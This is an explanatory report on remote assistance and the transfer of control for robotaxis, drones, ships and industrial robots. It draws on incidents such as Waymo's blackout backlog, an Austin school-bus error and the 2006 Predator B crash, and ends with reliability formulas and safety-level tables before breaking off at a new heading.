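Clearing the backlog takes longer than creating it. If requests then fall to 15 a minute, which the operators could easily handle on a normal day, the queue shrinks by only five a minute and lasts another half hour. This may help explain why so many of San Francisco's reports came after Waymo had suspended its service, although congestion and the recall of the cars could also have had this effect.

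The example assumes that requests keep arriving at the same rate, but a car that is waiting for an answer usually sends no new questions. Take a fleet of 800 cars in which each moving car sends a request every 23 minutes on average. With all of them moving, that makes 35 requests a minute. As more cars stop, fewer remain to send requests, and the backlog grows more slowly:

| Minutes since the surge began | Waiting cars if 35 requests arrive every minute | Waiting cars if stopped cars send no requests |
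|---|---|---|
| 10 | 150 | 121 |
| 30 | 450 | 251 |
| 60 | 900, more than the whole fleet | 318 |

In the second case, the queue levels off at about 343 cars, because the other 457 send only as many requests as the operators can answer. Each request then takes about 17 minutes. 43% of the fleet would be standing still, although the queue would look stable on a manager's screen.

Stopped cars also block streets, which makes the remaining scenes harder to judge. If the average answer takes 45 seconds instead of 30, the ten operators clear only 13.3 requests a minute, and the queue levels off at about 495 cars, with a wait of 37 minutes. The order of the answers also matters. Smith noticed that some robotaxis were blocking others, so if an agent helps the car at the back of a line first, it still can't move until somebody frees the one in front.

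With the same figures, eighteen operators could keep up with 35 requests a minute, but they would have to be on duty before the surge. If a blackout marker halved the requests to 17.5 a minute, the original ten operators could keep up. A time limit after which the car pulls over would keep waiting cars out of traffic, provided they could find space at the kerb, but it would not shorten the queue.

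If each answer again takes 30 seconds, Waymo's 70 agents could handle 140 requests a minute, or one from each of 3,000 cars every 21 minutes. That is probably ample on an ordinary day, when cars in different cities need help at different times. A blackout is a common-cause failure that makes hundreds of cars request the same kind of help within minutes, so staffing for average demand gives little protection. Some agents may also be unable to handle these requests, because each agent needs the right certificate.

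### A wrong answer about a school bus

A remote operator's prompt answer can also be wrong. On 12 January 2026, a school bus in Austin, Texas, was stopped to pick up pupils with its red lights flashing and its stop arms out. An empty Waymo car coming the other way stopped for it, as Texas law requires. According to NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the US accident investigation agency, the car then sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still out.

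Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt. The case is still important because the driving system had already stopped the car, as the law required, before the advice led it to pass the bus.

It also shows a limit of the main safeguard in remote assistance. All seven companies told Markey that their driving systems can reject unsafe advice. This works well when the car can detect the danger itself, as it did with the cyclist. But this car sent the question because its software was uncertain whether the bus was loading pupils, so it could not reliably check the answer. The lane ahead was presumably clear, so a check for collisions alone would have found nothing wrong.

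Markey's office asks whether the agent held an American driving licence and whether a slow connection had delivered outdated information. The lack of a licence is an unlikely explanation, because only Waymo's overseas agents lack American licences and this agent was in Michigan. A delay of a few tenths of a second is also unlikely to matter when both the car and the bus are standing still. Poor image quality, a badly framed view or a hurried look could have caused the mistake. The NTSB has not yet determined the cause.

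The system could allow for such errors by requiring stronger evidence before accepting a "no", since a wrong "no" put children at risk and a wrong "yes" would only have made the car wait briefly. A second agent might catch some mistakes, but may well make the same mistake if both agents are looking at the same poor picture.

The incident was one of several in Austin. In December 2025, Waymo recalled 3,067 vehicles to update their software after some cars passed school buses, but more cases followed in January. Koopman reports in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the school district asked Waymo to stop operating while school buses were running, and that Waymo refused.

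Remote staff also helped after a Waymo car in Santa Monica struck a pupil, who suffered minor injuries, and stopped in its lane. The NTSB reports that an agent called the emergency services and later directed the car to the kerb. This is close to what Koopman recommended after the Cruise crash, in which the car moved off before anyone had checked where the victim was. But Waymo says in its letter that its cars can pull over after a collision "with or without this confirmation" from an agent, so the design still relies on the car to detect whether anyone is underneath it.

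### Rules in California, Germany and the UK

California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) adopted new rules for automated vehicles on 28 April 2026. The rules set standards for remote drivers and remote assistants, including licence qualifications, permits and training, according to the DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*. Companies must also report when their vehicles become immobilised. Digital Policy Alert's *California Department of Motor Vehicles autonomous vehicle regulations* (2026) gives 1 July as the start date for the emergency-response provisions.

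Two provisions address the problems that San Francisco described. According to the California DMV, companies must answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds, and local emergency officials can issue electronic directives to clear vehicles from an area. During the blackout, the city sent messages at 5:32 and 5:37 p.m. asking companies to avoid the area of a fire, but a Waymo car was still blocking a nearby street at 5:43. The new directives should give such requests more force. The time limit on calls is easier to meet, because a company could answer within 30 seconds and still take half an hour to move the car.

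Police officers in California can now issue a notice of noncompliance when they see a driverless car commit an apparent traffic violation. The manufacturer has 72 hours to respond, according to Covington's *California's New AV Rules Open Door to Heavy-Duty Deployment* (2026). The DMV can also restrict a company's fleet size, which would limit how many cars could need help at once.

Germany has regulated remote assistance since 2021. Its Road Traffic Act requires a technical supervisor for every driverless vehicle, a person who can deactivate the driving system and approve manoeuvres that it proposes. If the radio link breaks, the vehicle must reach a minimal risk condition by itself. A separate ordinance has allowed remote driving since December 2025, for a trial period of five years. It treats the remote driver as the driver of the vehicle, with heavier duties than the technical supervisor.

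The UK's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 provides for journeys without a responsible person on board. A licensed operator will have to detect and respond to problems during these journeys, but the government does not expect the full scheme to take effect until the second half of 2027. In 2023, the Law Commission of England and Wales recommended banning remote driving from abroad until international agreements make enforcement possible. It also advised that remote drivers should not be liable for faults beyond their control, such as a failed connection. Under these recommendations, Waymo's agents in the Philippines would be a different case from remote drivers there, because the agents only give advice.

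### What critics want, and how companies reply

The United States has no federal standard for remote assistance. Markey (2026) urged NHTSA to supervise it, and he plans a bill that would cover where operators work, how long transmission may take, what qualifications staff need and what companies must report (Office of Senator Edward J. Markey, 2026). Missy Cummings, a robotics professor and former NHTSA adviser, calls for federal rules that guarantee backup remote operations in a catastrophic failure (Carrier Management, 2025).

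Critics object most strongly to Waymo's use of overseas staff. Carter (2026), a Republican congressman, asked the Transportation Department to investigate the practice, citing road safety and national security. Waymo replies that its agents only give advice, that distance matters less than network quality, and that staff abroad need a valid local driving licence, a clean record and training in American road rules. Changing Lanes, a transport newsletter, adds that remote assistance should not be treated as a scandal because it has long been public knowledge.

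Waymo has the better argument about delay, because the extra 100 milliseconds in each direction matter little to a car that keeps driving or waits safely. The critics have a stronger case about local knowledge, because an agent who has never driven in the United States may not recognise how strict its school-bus laws are. But training can address this, and the only documented error of this kind came from an agent in Michigan, so a rule moving every job back to the United States would not have prevented it.

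The companies' position on disclosure is harder to defend. Axios' *Senator calls for federal oversight of remote helpers for autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that none of the seven would say how often its vehicles receive help. Markey concludes that the public cannot judge how autonomous the vehicles are. Waymo says that its requests per mile have fallen over time, and that the raw number of requests is immaterial because its system resolves most of them before an agent answers. That is a reasonable objection to ranking companies by their number of requests. Motional's experience suggests that the type of request can also change quickly. Unusual static obstacles accounted for about 90% of its remote interactions in 2022 and about 6% by 2026.

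Emergency planners need to know the highest rate of requests, the number of agents who can answer them and how long the slowest answers take. These figures determine whether cars will block a street in the next blackout, and an average over millions of miles doesn't show them. Waymo at first withheld even its number of stalled cars as a trade secret, according to Axios' *Waymo stays mum on stalled robotaxi numbers and blackout timeline* (2026), then released it three weeks later with no obvious harm to the company.

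San Francisco has asked the CPUC to publish data on the number, duration and location of stops. It also wants companies to write emergency plans that grow with their fleets, consult local agencies about them and test them in joint exercises. Waymo told the commission that the blackout raised no safety or reliability issues for the proceeding to address, because the company had already identified improvements. A company could settle the point better than either side's assurances by simulating several hundred simultaneous requests, with one of its centres offline, and measuring how many cars were still standing in traffic after five minutes. Zoox says it monitors how busy its operators are and takes robotaxis out of service when the operators have too much to do, and such a test could evaluate that measure.

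## Transferring control between authorised operators

A remote assistant can help a car without taking control of it, but control of many machines has to be transferred while they are running. A surveillance drone can stay in the air for longer than its pilot's shift, so another pilot may have to take over. A technician takes over a robot from the production line's controller to teach it a new path, and a police officer may have to drive a robotaxi out of an ambulance's way. If a transfer goes wrong, the machine can end up under the control of the wrong person, two people or nobody.

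### Three parts of authority

Authority to control a machine has three parts. Legal entitlement means a law, licence, employer or contract allows the person to command the machine. Technical access means the machine acts on the person's commands because they have the right key, login, radio link or console. Acceptance means the person knows they are taking control and has agreed to it. An authorised operator has entitlement and access, but a transfer is complete only when the operator has also accepted control.

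| Missing part | Result | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Legal entitlement | The machine obeys somebody who should not command it | A former contractor's login still works |
| Technical access | The right person gives orders and the machine does not respond | Highway patrol officers cannot reach anyone who can stop a robotaxi |
| Acceptance | The previous operator has let go, and the new one does not know they are in charge | A fallback user sleeps through a takeover request |

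Usually, a regulator or employer grants the entitlement to operate the machine, an IT department issues the login, and the operator decides at the time of handover whether to accept control. An employee who leaves on Friday may therefore have a working login until Monday, and a newly appointed operator may not have one yet.

### Six steps of a transfer

Before a transfer starts, the machine should be in a condition that it can hold until the transfer is over, such as monitored standstill for a robot or level flight on autopilot for an aircraft. A sound transfer then has six steps:

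1. Identify the receiver and check their credentials. The check should cover this machine and this task, since a person with a licence for one type of drone may not know how to fly another.
2. Match the control settings. At the moment of the switch, the machine starts to obey the levers and switches at the new station, whatever position they happen to be in.
3. Brief the receiver on what the machine is doing, which faults it has and what it will do next.
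4. Have the receiver accept explicitly, in words or with a deliberate action. Silence or a touch on the controls could mean something else.
5. Confirm that exactly one station commands the machine, for example by making a small input at the new station and checking that the machine responds, while the old station's controls have no effect.
6. Keep a way back. The previous operator stays available until the new one has shown that they can control the machine.

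In an emergency the operators may have to shorten the briefing, but they should still match the settings, because this takes seconds and a mismatch can create a second emergency. A drone flying at 220 knots (113 m/s) covers about 3.4 kilometres during a 30-second check, which does no harm if the autopilot is holding it in clear airspace.

### Spoken exchange and single point of control

Pilots who share a cockpit transfer control verbally, and the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) recommends a three-part exchange. The pilot giving up control says "You have the flight controls". The other pilot takes hold of the controls and answers "I have the flight controls". The first pilot then repeats "You have the flight controls" and looks to confirm that the other is flying. The exchange makes acceptance explicit, and someone is always flying the aircraft because the first pilot keeps flying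 until the other has answered.

Two pilots can still move the controls at once after agreeing aloud who has control. In Airbus airliners with sidesticks, the flight computers add the two pilots' inputs, and a voice warns of a dual input. If one pilot pulls back and the other pushes forward by the same amount, the inputs cancel out. Either pilot can press a button to take priority.

Industrial robots rely on equipment instead. Under the 2011 edition of ISO 10218-1, once a worker had put a robot under the control of a handheld teaching device, the control system had to prevent any other source from starting movement or changing that selection. The 2025 edition of ISO 10218-2 covers remote control in more detail. It has separate clauses on single point of control and on the choice between local and remote control, and it requires the instruction handbook to cover remote interventions. An article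 by the safety-switch maker IDEC, *Behind the ISO 10218 series safety standards updates in 2025* (2026), lists a further clause on all three subjects among the additions.

A technical lock suits a robot cell because a remote engineer may not be able to see who is standing next to the arm. The worker inside needs to know that nobody elsewhere can start it. But the lock does not ensure that the person at the active control station knows about a half-finished weld or a faulty gripper. Pilots get this kind of information from a briefing, and robot cell operators need one too when shifts change. The lock and the briefing protect against different mistakes, so a machine that can hurt people quickly should have both.

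### The Predator B crash near Nogales

An American border-surveillance drone crashed in 2006 because its pilot transferred control without matching the settings. The NTSB's *Safety Recommendation* (2007), a letter to the agency that operated the drone, describes the crash in detail.

U.S. Customs and Border Protection (CBP) was using a Predator B, an uncrewed aircraft with a wingspan of 20 metres, to patrol the Mexican border at night. An employee of the manufacturer, General Atomics, flew it from a ground station at Sierra Vista, Arizona. The station had two nearly identical consoles. The pilot used one, and a Border Patrol agent operated the camera from the other. If the pilot's console failed, the pilot could transfer control of the aircraft to the camera console. The function of one lever depended on whether its console was controlling the aircraft or the camera.

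| Lever position | Console controls the aircraft | Console controls the camera |
|---|---|---|
| Forward | Opens the fuel valve | Opens the camera's iris |
| Middle | Closes the fuel valve and shuts down the engine | Locks the iris |
| Back | Turns the propeller blades edge-on to the wind | Closes the iris |

The camera operator normally left the lever on the camera console in the middle position. On 25 April 2006 the pilot's console locked up, and the pilot switched control of the aircraft to the camera console without consulting the checklist, which required moving that lever forward first. Because the lever was still in the middle, the switch closed the fuel valve and the engine stopped.

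The pilot saw that the aircraft was losing height but did not know why. The main display at the camera console was not showing engine data. A second display listed many warnings without ranking them by urgency, and every fault set off the same tone. He could not tell whether the camera console had locked up as well. Telemetry later showed that the console was working. The NTSB concluded that he should have been able to restart the engine if he had recognised the problem quickly.

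Without its engine, the aircraft ran on batteries and shut down equipment to save power, including its satellite link and its transponder, which reports an aircraft's identity and height to air traffic control. The pilot then started the lost-link procedure, a preset route the aircraft flies by itself when it has no connection. The aircraft began to follow the route but kept sinking until it was too low for a direct radio link. The aircraft could not reopen the fuel valve and restart the engine automatically. It hit the ground at about 3:50 a.m., within 100 yards of a house, and hurt nobody. The crash came eight hours after take-off, according to AeroSafety World (2007).

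NTSB named the pilot's failure to use the checklist as a probable cause, together with the absence of a flight instructor. CBP had approved this pilot to fly the Predator B only with an instructor in the ground station, so he was flying outside the terms of that approval. After the lockup, he first used a mobile phone to call the instructor, who was in a building across the airfield. Under the flight manual, an avionics technician should also have replaced the camera operator and helped with the checklist. A technician was present, but the pilot moved to the second console himself. He was therefore both giving up control and receiving it, and nobody else was in a position to ask about the lever.

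The pilot's training had not prepared him well. He had flown the older Predator A, whose console has no such lever, for 519 hours, and the Predator B for only 27. CBP required 200 hours in crewed aircraft and 200 in uncrewed ones, but did not require any of them to be on a particular model. His training records mentioned emergency procedures without specifying which ones he had practised.

The design let a simple omission have very serious consequences, as it had before. In July 2004 the engine of a similar Coast Guard aircraft stopped after a switch between operating positions, though that crew restarted it. The FAA report *A Summary of Unmanned Aircraft Accident/Incident Data* (Williams, 2004) describes an Air Force Predator whose crew carried out the steps of a handover between ground stations in the wrong order. This turned off the engine and the stabilisation system, and the aircraft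 dived and crashed. Williams concludes that many of the accidents could have been anticipated by analysing controls and procedures.

The ground station also had to rely on its backup console too often. Its logbook recorded nine lockups in three months, two of them before take-off on the day of the crash. Staff usually restarted the system without looking for the cause. After the last lockup before the flight, they swapped the main circuit boards of the two consoles, which may only have moved the fault to the backup.

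Nine lockups in three months is a rate of 36 a year. Suppose that the seven that did not happen just before this flight all led to a transfer in the air, or 28 a year, and that a pilot forgets the lever once in every 50 transfers. The chance of at least one engine shutdown in a year is then:

1 − 0.98^28 ≈ 0.43, or 43%.

A pilot who follows a checklist 98% of the time is fairly reliable, but the checklist was the only safeguard against transferring control with mismatched levers. An interlock that blocks the transfer while the lever positions differ would remove most of this risk. Such a change was proposed after the crash, but the NTSB could not assess it because CBP and General Atomics had not released the details. An interlock also needs an emergency override, because a failed console could report the wrong lever position and cause the interlock to block an urgent transfer.

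### When the link drops

When the data connection between an uncrewed machine and its operator is lost, which is called lost link, everyone loses technical access at once. A drone's operator is still entitled to command it but cannot, so the drone has to follow instructions it received earlier. Small drones usually have three options.

| Response | When it suits | How it can fail |
|---|---|---|
| Hold position | The interruption is likely to be short | The battery runs down, or the drone drifts if it has also lost satellite navigation |
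| Return to the launch point | The route is clear and the battery is sufficient | The drone hits something taller than its return height, or runs out of power in a headwind |
| Land at once | The ground below is empty, or the battery is nearly flat | The drone comes down on a road, on water or among people |

Designers often combine holding, returning and landing. The drone holds for a few seconds in case the signal comes back, then returns, and lands early if the battery gets too low. A headwind can slow the return considerably. A drone with an airspeed of 12 m/s covers two kilometres in under three minutes in calm conditions. Against an 8 m/s headwind it advances at only 4 m/s, so the same trip takes more than eight minutes. The software therefore has to estimate the wind before starting the return.

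A large aircraft cannot land wherever it loses its link, so CBP's Predator B flew in a loop and waited for the connection to return. If the connection never returned, the aircraft could not land and would run out of fuel and crash somewhere along the route. The Predator B could fly for more than 30 hours, so one that lost its link eight hours into a flight could circle for most of a day before it crashed. NTSB found that nobody had used a standard method to keep these loops away from towns and valuable property, and recommended a route that ended in a safe area for a crash landing. CBP had also changed some routes without telling air traffic control.

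A direct radio link needs a clear line to the antenna, so its range depends on the aircraft's height. Over flat ground, the range in kilometres is about 4.1 times the square root of the height in metres, which gives about 225 kilometres from 3,000 metres and about 70 from 300 metres. Mountains shorten the range. One CBP pilot set a lost-link height at take-off and did not raise it when the aircraft reached an area that required a higher one. If the link had failed, the aircraft would have descended to that height, which would have made reconnection harder and might have taken it out of its reserved airspace.

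Accident records give some idea of how often lost links contribute to crashes. Whitlock (2014), in the Washington Post investigation *When Drones Fall From the Sky*, counted more than 400 major accidents involving large American military drones since 2001, and found that links had been disrupted or lost in more than a quarter of the most serious ones. Wild, Murray and Baxter (2016), in *Exploring Civil Drone Accidents and Incidents to Help Prevent Potential Air Disasters*, analysed 152 civil events and found that equipment problems contributed more often than human error. In the military data that Williams reviewed, human factors contributed to 21% to 68% of accidents, depending on the type of aircraft.

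None of these figures gives the chance that a lost-link procedure will work, because a drone that loses its link and flies home normally leaves no accident report. An accident can also cause the lost link, as it did near Nogales, where the aircraft lost contact because its engine had already stopped. To calculate a failure rate, researchers would need a count of every lost link, including the harmless ones. NTSB's *Public Meeting of October 16, 2007* (2007) urged the FAA to make operators report, within 30 days, every malfunction that affected safety. Those reports could have supplied part of that count.

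### Control centres for ships

Control of a cargo ship without a crew can pass between operators many times on one voyage, because the people ashore work in shifts and one control centre may hand the ship over to another. The International Maritime Organization (IMO), the United Nations agency for shipping, has adopted the International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships. According to IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships*, the non-mandatory code took effect for cargo ships on 1 July 2026. These ships must still comply with the mandatory conventions for conventional ships. U.S. Coast Guard (2026) gives a minimum size of 500 gross tonnage, a measure of a ship's internal volume.

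PortCalls' *IMO adopts safety code for autonomous ships as AI tech advances* reports that the master keeps overall responsibility for the ship at all times, even when not on board. The master therefore remains entitled to command, and responsibility does not pass to the software or to whoever is at the console. IMO's safety committee had already agreed in 2023 that the master should have the means to intervene whenever necessary, at any level of autonomy, but a master ashore cannot do so without a connection to the ship.

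The code largely leaves national administrations to set the qualifications for remote operations centre staff. Infomarine's *IMO reaches milestone with the adoption of first ever MASS Code* reports that an administration "may" consider the existing training and watchkeeping standards for seafarers when setting these requirements. The administration may also designate the centre as a place directly associated with the ship's bridge, which should make it easier to apply rules written for officers on board. A centre that serves ships from three countries could therefore face three sets of requirements for the same job.

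These differences may persist for several years. In December 2026, IMO's safety committee is due to plan a trial period for the voluntary code. gCaptain reports that IMO aims to adopt a mandatory version by 1 July 2030 and bring it into force on 1 January 2032. Until then, the quality of a handover depends mainly on the operator and the ship's national administration. A short gap in command is usually harmless in mid-ocean but could cause a collision in a busy strait, because a ship at 15 knots travels half a nautical mile in two minutes.

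### Two stations in command, or none

Operators at two stations may both claim control after a network fault. Suppose station A loses contact with a drone, station B takes over, and A's connection then returns. A's operator still believes they are flying the drone. If the drone responds to both operators by averaging their commands, it could fly straight into an obstacle when one steers left to avoid it and the other steers right.

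It is safest to settle the conflict on board the drone, because the stations may be unable to communicate with each other. At each transfer, the drone can issue a new number and then carry out only commands that include it. If a late command arrives from station A with the old number, the drone rejects it and notifies A's operator that control has moved. An emergency stop on an industrial robot is an exception, since anyone near the arm should be able to stop it, whoever is in control.

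The same method can detect that nobody is in control. The active station has to renew its number regularly, and if it doesn't do so within a set time, the number expires and the machine begins its lost-link response. With a limit of three seconds, a drone flying at 113 m/s travels 340 metres before it responds, which is acceptable at high altitude. A robot arm moving at 250 mm/s would travel 75 centimetres, which is far too much if a person is beside it. But a very short limit causes spurious stops whenever there is a brief network delay, so designers have to set the limit separately for each machine.

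Renewals show only that a station is working. The operator may have left the room, or two operators may each think that the other is in charge. Only explicit acceptance protects against these problems, and it works best if the previous operator keeps control until the machine has registered the acceptance. If the previous station has failed and cannot keep control, the machine has to stay safe without an operator until somebody accepts control.

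### Police officers and driverless cars

When an officer directs a driverless car, the automated driving system stays in control. It has to recognise the order, follow it and retain it, as a human driver would. Control passes to the officer only if they get in and drive the car away.

On 8 May 2026 a Waymo car approached a junction where police were directing traffic by hand. TecnoAndroid's *Waymo, doppio richiamo per 4.488 robotaxi*, which summarises the company's filing with NHTSA, reports that the car stopped at the line when an officer signalled it to. Crossing traffic then hid the officer from view. When the junction appeared clear, the car drove into it and collided with a vehicle that came out from behind a large obstruction.

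The car had obeyed the officer's order to stop only while it could see the officer. A human driver knows that the order still applies when a lorry blocks the view. Robots already treat emergency stop commands this way, keeping them active until somebody resets them. A car that did the same with an officer's order would wait for a signal to go. If the officer walked away without giving one, the car would need a fallback, such as asking remote assistance after a minute, to avoid blocking the junction.

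According to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*, Waymo finished updating the software on 6 November and filed a recall on 19 November, along with another for cars that enter closed freeway lanes. Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that each recall covers 4,488 vehicles, apparently the whole fleet. Waymo did not yet have a permanent fix for the closed-lane problem, so it took its cars off freeways.

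California had already banned Waymo's autonomous vehicles from its freeways on 11 November, citing an "imminent hazard to public safety". The Straits Times' *California bans Waymo autonomous vehicles from state freeways* reports that two incidents led to the ban. On 5 November, three cars drove into a construction zone on US 101, and the next day a car on Interstate 280 tried to pass highway patrol vehicles conducting a traffic break. In a traffic break, patrol cars weave slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, often so that crews can clear debris ahead (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*).

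Suppose the patrol holds traffic at 50 km/h for the 10 kilometres before the debris, while the last cars ahead of it drive on at 100 km/h. Those cars reach the debris after six minutes and the held traffic reaches it after 12, so the crew has six minutes of empty road. A car that gets past the patrol halfway along and speeds up to 100 km/h arrives after nine minutes, in the middle of the period when the crew believes the road is clear.

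The officers on Interstate 280 had the authority to stop the car but no technical means to do it. Freedom Bunker's *Waymo Pulls Robotaxis Off Freeways Nationwide* (2026) reports that several of them had to block it with their vehicles, and that the highway patrol had no communication with Waymo about the incident. California's new electronic directives let emergency officials clear cars from an area. But a traffic break moves along the road and may be over before anyone sends a directive, so the car has to recognise the patrol's manoeuvre by itself.

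Waymo stresses that the closed-lane incidents caused no collisions or injuries. According to Rivers, the company counted eight incidents between 1 October and 6 November and another three on 9 November. Eleven incidents without an injury are weak evidence of safety, because even if one in five such incidents caused an injury, there would be about a 9% chance of seeing none in 11. The California DMV's freeway ban is also easier to justify because an earlier repair had failed. Freedom Bunker reports that Waymo recalled 3,871 cars after seven of them entered closed lanes on 18 May, and returned to freeways from late July with new software. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will last until Waymo shows it has taken effective corrective action, after which the regulator will review whether the cars can return.

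When an officer needs to move the car, the officer takes control of it, so the company has to establish who is asking. Hogan raises the problem of someone who directs traffic but is not a police officer. A strict identity check protects the car from thieves, but it can delay an ambulance if the car is in the way, as a Waymo car was in Austin. One compromise is to make the check stricter when the risk is greater. A car could stop for anybody who appears to be directing traffic, but require confirmation from the company or a dispatcher before letting that person drive.

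### An intruder with valid credentials

Authentication can show that someone has the right key without showing that they are entitled to use it. *Malicious Control System Cyber Security Attack Case Study* (Abrams and Weiss, 2008) describes an attack on the sewage system of Maroochy Shire in Australia in 2000. A man who had worked for the contractor that installed the control system used its software and a radio to send commands to the pumping stations. He still had technical access after his entitlement ended with his job, and his commands caused about 800,000 litres of raw sewage to escape.

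Operators can reduce this risk by issuing credentials that expire at the end of each shift and by requiring a second person to approve a transfer to an unfamiliar station. These measures would not stop an intruder who takes over a session already under way. Limits built into the machine would still apply, because they do not depend on who gives the commands. If a car accepts remote driving only below 10 mph, as Tesla says its cars do, an intruder cannot use that function to drive it at motorway speed. But the limit also applies to the rightful operator, who may need to move the car quickly out of danger.

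The rightful operator also needs a way to take back control that the intruder cannot block, such as a switch on the machine or a separate link with different keys. For a fixed robot, this can be a stop button that works without a login, since the main harm from a false stop is lost production time. A remote command that stops every car in a fleet is much more dangerous, because an intruder could use it to leave a hundred cars standing in traffic, as the system failure in Wuhan did. A fleet-wide stop therefore needs at least as much protection as remote driving.

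## Measuring how reliable these modes are

A simple formula estimates how much harm remains when a machine relies on a stop, a standby state or a handover:

H = λ[(1 − c) + c(1 − s)] + μh

H is the expected number of harmful events per hour of operation. λ is the rate of dangerous faults, c is the detection coverage, and s is the share of detected faults for which the safe response succeeds. μ is the rate of spurious stops, and h is the chance that a spurious stop does harm. Inside the brackets, 1 − c is the share of dangerous faults that the machine misses, and c(1 − s) is the share that it detects but fails to handle.

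The formula assumes that every unhandled fault does harm. This is pessimistic, since a car whose rear radar fails unnoticed on an empty road will probably complete its trip. The formula also assumes that a successful response does no harm, which is optimistic for a car that stops in a traffic lane.

### A worked example

Suppose a vehicle has one dangerous fault per 10,000 hours, and c and s are both 99%. The vehicle then handles 98.01% of faults (0.99 × 0.99), and the remaining 1.99% cause about two harmful events per million hours. If it also makes one spurious stop every 500 hours, and one in 1,000 of those stops does harm, spurious stops add another two harmful events per million hours. These figures are invented, but they show that reducing spurious stops can matter as much as handling more faults.

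| Change | Harm from faults, per million hours | Harm from spurious stops | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 | 2.00 | 3.99 |
| s rises to 99.99% | 1.01 | 2.00 | 3.01 |
| c and s both rise to 99.99% | 0.02 | 2.00 | 2.02 |
| c rises to 99.9%, but spurious stops double | 1.10 | 4.00 | 5.10 |

Making the safe response 100 times less likely to fail only halves the harm from faults, because the machine still misses 1% of them. In the last row, more sensitive monitoring misses a tenth as many faults, but the extra false alarms do more harm than the better detection prevents. With these figures, the extra sensitivity is worthwhile only if it increases spurious stops by less than about 45%.

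The balance between false alarms and missed faults depends on h, which is much lower in a fenced robot cell than on a motorway. A factory can therefore accept many more false alarms to catch one more fault.

A false alarm contributed to a crash in California in October 2021, when a Pony.ai test car hit a road divider and a traffic sign. The California State Assembly's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), a background paper for a legislative hearing, says the car crashed within 2.5 seconds of its driving system shutting down. A diagnostic function that could mistake a tiny rounding error for a mismatch in the car's position had triggered the shutdown, which was more dangerous than the error itself.

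### Integrity levels and performance levels

Engineers rarely know s exactly, so safety standards sort functions into bands. IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronic systems, defines four safety integrity levels. ISO 13849-1, for machinery, defines the performance levels from a to e that the industrial robot standard uses. The two sets of levels correspond roughly.

| Performance level | Safety integrity level | Dangerous failures, for functions in frequent use | Chance of failing when needed, for rarely used functions |
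|---|---|---|---|
| a | None | One per 10,000 to 100,000 hours | Not defined |
| b and c | 1 | One per 100,000 to 1 million hours | 1 in 10 to 1 in 100 |
| d | 2 | One per 1 million to 10 million hours | 1 in 100 to 1 in 1,000 |
| e | 3 | One per 10 million to 100 million hours | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 |
| None | 4 | One per 100 million to 1 billion hours | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 |

A robot's protective stop may have to work several times an hour, so its failure rate per hour is the useful measure. For functions that a machine needs no more than once a year, IEC 61508 uses the chance that the function fails when needed. If the vehicle in the example runs for 3,000 hours a year, it has a dangerous fault about once every three years, so it falls into this group.

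The chance that a rarely used function fails when needed is part of 1 − s. An s of 99% lies on the border between levels 1 and 2, and 99.99% on the border between levels 3 and 4, so the manufacturer would have to move up two levels to halve the harm from faults. Better detection therefore looks like the cheaper investment if it doesn't cause many more false alarms.

The standards also set requirements for the development process, because software does not wear out and programming errors are present from the start. But a level only describes how reliably a function meets its specification. It would have been little help in the Cruise crash, where the car pulled over as its designers had specified for a side impact.

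### Why a rarely used mode needs proof tests

Rarely used equipment, such as a car's fallback channel, can fail unnoticed. Automatic self-checks find some of these failures. Technicians find others with a proof test, in which they operate the equipment and check that it works.

If hidden failures occur at a constant low rate λ_u and technicians test every T hours, the average chance that the function has already failed when the machine needs it is about:

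λ_u × T / 2

If a backup brake has an average of one hidden failure per million hours and is tested every year (8,760 hours), the average chance that it fails when needed is about 0.0044, within the band for safety integrity level 2. Testing the same brake every ten years raises the chance to about 0.044, within level 1, and testing it monthly lowers it to about 0.0004, within level 3.

Most proof tests, like the static test of a robot's brake, are incomplete. Suppose that the yearly test finds only 90% of the possible failures, and that the other 10% remain hidden for the brake's ten-year life. The average chance of failure is then:

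0.9 × 0.0044 + 0.1 × 0.044 ≈ 0.0083

This is nearly twice the figure for a perfect test.

Proof tests find broken equipment, but they do not show how often a working design succeeds. To show with 95% confidence that s is at least 99%, engineers need about 300 successful trials in a row. For 99.99%, they need about 30,000. At one fault per 10,000 hours, waiting for 30,000 natural faults would take 300 million hours, so engineers have to create faults deliberately, in simulation or on a test track. This works well for estimating s for known faults, but poorly for c, because engineers can only inject faults they have thought of.

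### When probabilities do not multiply

Engineers cannot simply multiply the failure probabilities of two channels to get the chance that both fail, because of common-cause failures like the one in the example of the car's fallback computer. They often model these failures with a beta factor, the share of failures that affect every channel at once. The following table is based on a beta factor of 5% and on channels that each fail on one demand in 100 and are all tested at the same time.

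| Number of channels | Failures per 100,000 demands, by simple multiplication | With no common causes, but shared test dates | With 5% common-cause failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 2 | 10 | 13 | 62 |
| 3 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 50 |

Testing both channels on the same dates matters because both are most likely to have failed just before the next test, but common-cause failures matter far more. When these are included, a third channel removes only about a fifth of the remaining failures, although simply multiplying the channels' failure probabilities would make the system appear 100 times more reliable.

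The same problem affects the product c × s. Suppose s is 99.99% for most faults, but 2% of faults are power failures that the machine detects and that also disable the safe response. The overall s falls to about 98%, and the harm from faults rises from 1.0 to 3.0 per million hours. Engineers therefore have to estimate s from the faults that trigger the response in practice, not from tests on an otherwise working machine.

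Common causes also affect h. If a faulty server stops a whole fleet once every 1,000 hours, μ is the same as if each car stopped at that rate at random times. But h is higher because all the cars need recovery at once, as in Wuhan.

### What surgical robots show

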